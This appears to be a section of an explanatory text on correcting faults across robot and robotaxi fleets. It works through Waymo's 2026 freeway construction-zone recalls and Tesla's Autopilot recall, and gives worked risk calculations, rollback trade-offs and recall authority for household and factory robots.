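| Advice | Do not use version 15 for clips; version 14 remains available |

This notice reveals no code, model weights or customer recordings. A factory that handles only brackets would probably want the new version, while one that handles mostly clips should keep the old one. If the maker had written only "improved grasping", neither factory could have told which version suited it.

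## Correcting a fault across the whole fleet

A fault in a fleet's shared software is present in every machine running that version, including those that have never shown it, whereas a human driver's bad habit doesn't pass to other drivers. The shared software is also an advantage, because one update can remove the fault from every machine.

Suppose a household robot's policy causes it to spill something hot near a person once in every 20,000 hours of work. A customer whose robot works 10 hours a day would wait about five and a half years, on average, for a spill. A maker with 1,000 such robots working the same hours would average one every two days. Each customer could reasonably think the robot was reliable, while a maker that collected the reports in one place would have clear evidence of a fault.

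Shared software also makes robots fail around the same time. If a dairy changes the cap on its milk bottles, every robot that mishandles the new cap may start spilling milk in the same week. A standby robot doesn't help if it runs the same policy. The update system can also spread a new fault as fast as a fix.

### The steps of a correction

Waymo's response to its freeway faults in May 2026 included most of the steps a fleet operator needs.

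| Step | What the operator does | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Stops the affected machines from doing the risky task | Restricted freeway driving on May 19, the day after seven cars entered construction zones |
| Find the cause | Works out why the machines failed | Blamed wrong priorities, poor recognition of the zones, or both |
| Fix | Changes the software, the procedures or both | Changed both |
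| Test | Checks the fix on old failures and new variations | Described no test results in its filing |
| Roll out | Installs the fix and tracks which machines have it | Updated its cars from June 16 to 29 |
| Check | Measures whether the fault has gone in normal use | Published no measurement |
| File | Reports the defect to the regulator | Reported it on June 12 and added details of the remedy on July 2 |

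Filing the defect report is the last step in the table, but it shouldn't wait for the others. US rules give a vehicle manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that one exists, even if it has no fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on June 8, and the company filed its report four days later (NHTSA, 2026). The June 17 version of the report still gave no detail about the remedy except that it would improve how the cars behaved in and around construction zones.

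Keeping the affected cars off highways did the most to protect people. The last car was updated six weeks after the May 18 incidents, but eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that the cars would avoid highways until they had the new software. This gave Waymo time to make the repair. Waymo had listed no such restriction while it corrected its school-bus fault the year before.

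A restriction also has to reach the machines quickly. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can electronically tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A robot maker could set a similar target for switching off a task, such as carrying hot liquids, across its whole fleet.

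Waymo's remedy included some protection in case the main fix failed. According to NHTSA's file on the recall, a car that detected it might be in a construction zone would respond better to emergency vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an example of the problem this addresses, a Bay Area couple's account of a car that sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

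### Three corrections to the freeway fault

The freeway fault first appeared in Phoenix, where one Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11 and five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

On May 18 the seven Bay Area cars got into closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones. Better information about planned closures helps a car avoid a closed ramp, but a car that meets cones on the freeway also has to recognise what they mean and give them enough weight. The June software update addressed this, and Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

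| Correction | What it changed | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| From April 20 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures | Seven on May 18 |
| June 16 to 29 | Improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars | Eight between October 1 and November 6 |
| November 6 | Reduced the cars' "exposure to closed freeway lanes" | Three on November 9 |

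The autumn figures come from Waymo's filing for recall 26E086, as reported by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Sources disagree about the date of the last three entries, which were on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The filing gives November 9, while Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5. The date matters because on November 5 the cars would not yet have had the latest correction, so their mistakes would not show whether it worked. The filing's date is more reliable, and it fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on November 17 placed the entries in the previous week.

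Reports also differ on the size of the November recall. The filing lists 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, but some coverage repeated the figure of 3,871 from the June recall. The June recall covered only the fifth generation because Waymo's other cars could not yet drive on freeways without a human. Since the November recall covers both generations, the fault probably lies in software they share, and newer hardware alone would not remove it.

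California's DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. It called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway service, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed recall 26E086 for the closed lanes, along with the recall over police hand signals. By then it had finished the update for hand signals but was still developing a remedy for closed lanes.

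### Waymo's account and its critics

Waymo says its cars hit nothing and hurt nobody in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and described the two recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also cites its low rate of serious crashes. That record is strong, but it excludes freeways, so it can't show that the cars are safe around freeway construction crews.

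A fault with 24 reported entries in seven months is hard to describe as "isolated". Fifteen of the 24 entries were clustered on three days, which is what a shared fault would produce. A layout of cones that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, whereas if one human driver makes a mistake there, the next hundred may not repeat it.

In June, before the autumn incidents, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had kept operating after an inadequate quick fix three times, counting its responses to floods and school buses. He thinks it should have investigated and considered taking its cars off the road after the single event of April 11. Stopping all freeway driving after every odd event would be excessive for a large fleet. But Waymo could easily have kept its cars away from planned ramp closures in Phoenix, and that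 might have prevented the five entries eight days later.

Koopman also noted that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he acknowledged that this does not prove the stories caused them. He asked why Waymo had not filed recalls when it made the quick fixes. This question is difficult for any fleet that learns, because each release corrects many small faults and a recall for each one would help nobody. A sensible rule would be to publish a notice whenever the company restricts operation for safety reasons, even if it has not yet decided whether the fault is a legal defect.

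The autumn entries suggest that haste is only part of the problem. The June fix was a full recall remedy, prepared while the cars stayed off freeways, but cars still entered closed lanes afterwards. Koopman wondered whether the switch to end-to-end machine learning had made fixes harder. Waymo's filings don't show whether it had, but the concern is plausible. When Pony.ai traced its 2021 crash to rounding errors, engineers could correct the faulty code. With a learned policy, they usually have to change the training and then infer from tests whether the behaviour has changed in situations they didn't test.

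### When to call a fault fixed

By June 29, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the remedy. A complete rollout doesn't show that the remedy works, so a company needs separate evidence of that.

The June update may well have helped. The reported entries stop after May and resume in October, and the cars were back on freeways for about three months of that time. But Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met in those months, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap was due to improvement or luck. Four weeks had also passed between entries before the update, from April 19 to May 18, partly because of the restrictions.

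The right unit of exposure for this fault is therefore the number of closures, and the required number can be set in advance. Suppose a faulty version enters one closure in every 500 it meets. By the rule of three, the new version would have to pass

3 × 500 = 1,500 closures

without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than that. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 15,000. These need to be different closures, because ten identical cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one.

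A company should collect some of this evidence before it sends driverless cars among construction workers. It can start with simulation and test tracks, then move to drives with a person at the wheel. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat, according to Potter, so it can still collect the data it needs despite its withdrawal. After that, the company could return to one area at a time and stop again after a single entry.

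California's restriction on Waymo will stay until the company demonstrates that its corrective action is effective, KQED reported. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars respond reliably to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and has given no timetable. This condition would be much more useful if the DMV published how many closures, and what kinds, it expects the cars to handle.

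### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall shows another way a remedy can reach the cars without solving the problem. It covered more than two million vehicles with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA had been investigating crashes in which drivers were not paying enough attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars an update with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver.

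In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into Tesla's update, the same kind of review it later opened into Waymo's school-bus remedy. It had identified 20 crashes involving Teslas that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open in 2025, more than a year later.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. Making part of the update optional is a clearer weakness, since the drivers most likely to misuse the system may also be the least likely to accept stricter checks.

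Robot makers will face the same choice between changing the machine and changing how people use it. If a home robot handles knives badly, the maker could display a warning or block the robot from picking them up. The block is much safer, and owners should not be able to switch it off.

### What a delay costs

Return to the 1,000 robots that each work 10 hours a day and cause one harmful event per 20,000 hours. Suppose the maker has a fix ready but takes 12 days to install it everywhere, as Waymo did with its school-bus hotfix. If no robot is restricted in the meantime, the fleet can work up to

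1,000 × 10 × 12 = 120,000 hours

with the fault, which means about six further events. This is the worst case, in which every robot waits until the last day. If the maker updates the same number each day, the average robot waits about six days and the expected number falls to about three.

Finding the cause and testing the fix take time too. The last column below assumes that they take 14 days before the rollout starts.

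| Response | Events during the rollout | Events including 14 days of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, and every robot waits until the last day | 6 | 13 |
| No restriction, with an even rollout | 3 | 10 |
| Immediate restriction that reaches 90% of robots, while the rest wait until the last day | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Restricting the robots on the first day, even incompletely, prevents far more harm than rolling out the fix faster two weeks later. It also removes the main reason to rush the fix, which is that people are exposed to the old fault until it is installed. The maker should install the fix on a few robots first, because a new release can cause a regression of its own. While the restriction is in place, the main drawback of this delay is that the robots do less work.

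These figures are averages, and a common trigger could produce all six events in one day. The maker should therefore consider how bad one event could be as well as the expected number, since a single serious burn would justify a restriction even though six dropped towels would not.

### Going back to an earlier version

Returning the fleet to its previous software, known as a rollback, can be the fastest correction because the old version already exists. It works for regressions such as the one in Waymo's August 2025 release. For the freeway fault, Waymo did not identify in its filings any earlier version that handled closures reliably, so there may have been no safe version to restore.

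A rollback can also bring back older faults. Suppose version 16 of a household robot's policy stopped it from leaving hot kettles near the edge of a worktop. Version 17 then wipes tables better but sometimes traps fingers in drawers. Going back to version 16 would fix the drawer problem. But if the maker kept only version 15 ready to install, the robot would start leaving hot kettles near the edge again after the rollback.

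To avoid this, the maker needs a list of the known faults in every version it might reinstall and the restriction each fault requires. For example, version 15 might be acceptable for a week if the robots stop handling hot liquids. Such restrictions are easier to apply when the limits on tasks, speed and force are in separate software from the policy, because the maker can then roll back the policy without rolling back the limits.

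Factories that handle different parts may want to stay on different versions. This is reasonable for a while, but the maker then has to correct every later fault in each version. The maker should set a date after which it will support only one.

### Recalling robots

Waymo could correct its freeway fleet quickly because it owned every car. A robot maker may have sold its machines to hundreds of customers. Some factories keep equipment off the internet or test every update before they accept it, and a household may leave its robot switched off for months. When that robot is switched back on, it could still have a fault that the maker corrected months earlier.

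Each robot could check for new safety restrictions before its first task of the day. If it couldn't connect for, say, a week, it would stop handling hot, sharp or heavy objects until it could. The maker would have to choose these limits carefully, because a disabled resident may depend on the robot during a long network failure. Factories without a connection could install signed updates by hand and confirm to the maker that they have done so. Sales contracts should let customers delay ordinary updates but not urgent safety restrictions.

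Differences between robots make it harder to check that a fix works. A stronger grip may stop a robot with soft fingers from dropping brackets but make a robot with metal fingers crush them. The maker should test the fix on every type of hand and measure the results at different kinds of site. An average across the fleet could hide a small group of robots that got worse.

Some faults also need a physical repair. If a batch of knee motors tends to fail, the maker can reduce the risk with software that limits how much the robots carry, but it would still have to find each robot and arrange to have the motors replaced, as in a traditional car recall.

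It is less clear who could order a robot recall in the United States. NHTSA's power covers motor vehicles and their equipment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household robots, usually by negotiating with the company, but it generally has no authority over machines made only for industrial use. OSHA can order an employer to correct a hazard at its own site, but it can't make the manufacturer recall the same robot from other factories. In the European Union, national authorities can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall dangerous machinery, including machines used only at work.

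Until US law fills this gap, factory customers can write recall terms into their contracts. The maker would have to notify every affected site, switch off the dangerous task, and pay for any physical repair. Before switching the task back on, it would also have to show each customer how it tested the fix and how often the fault had occurred since.
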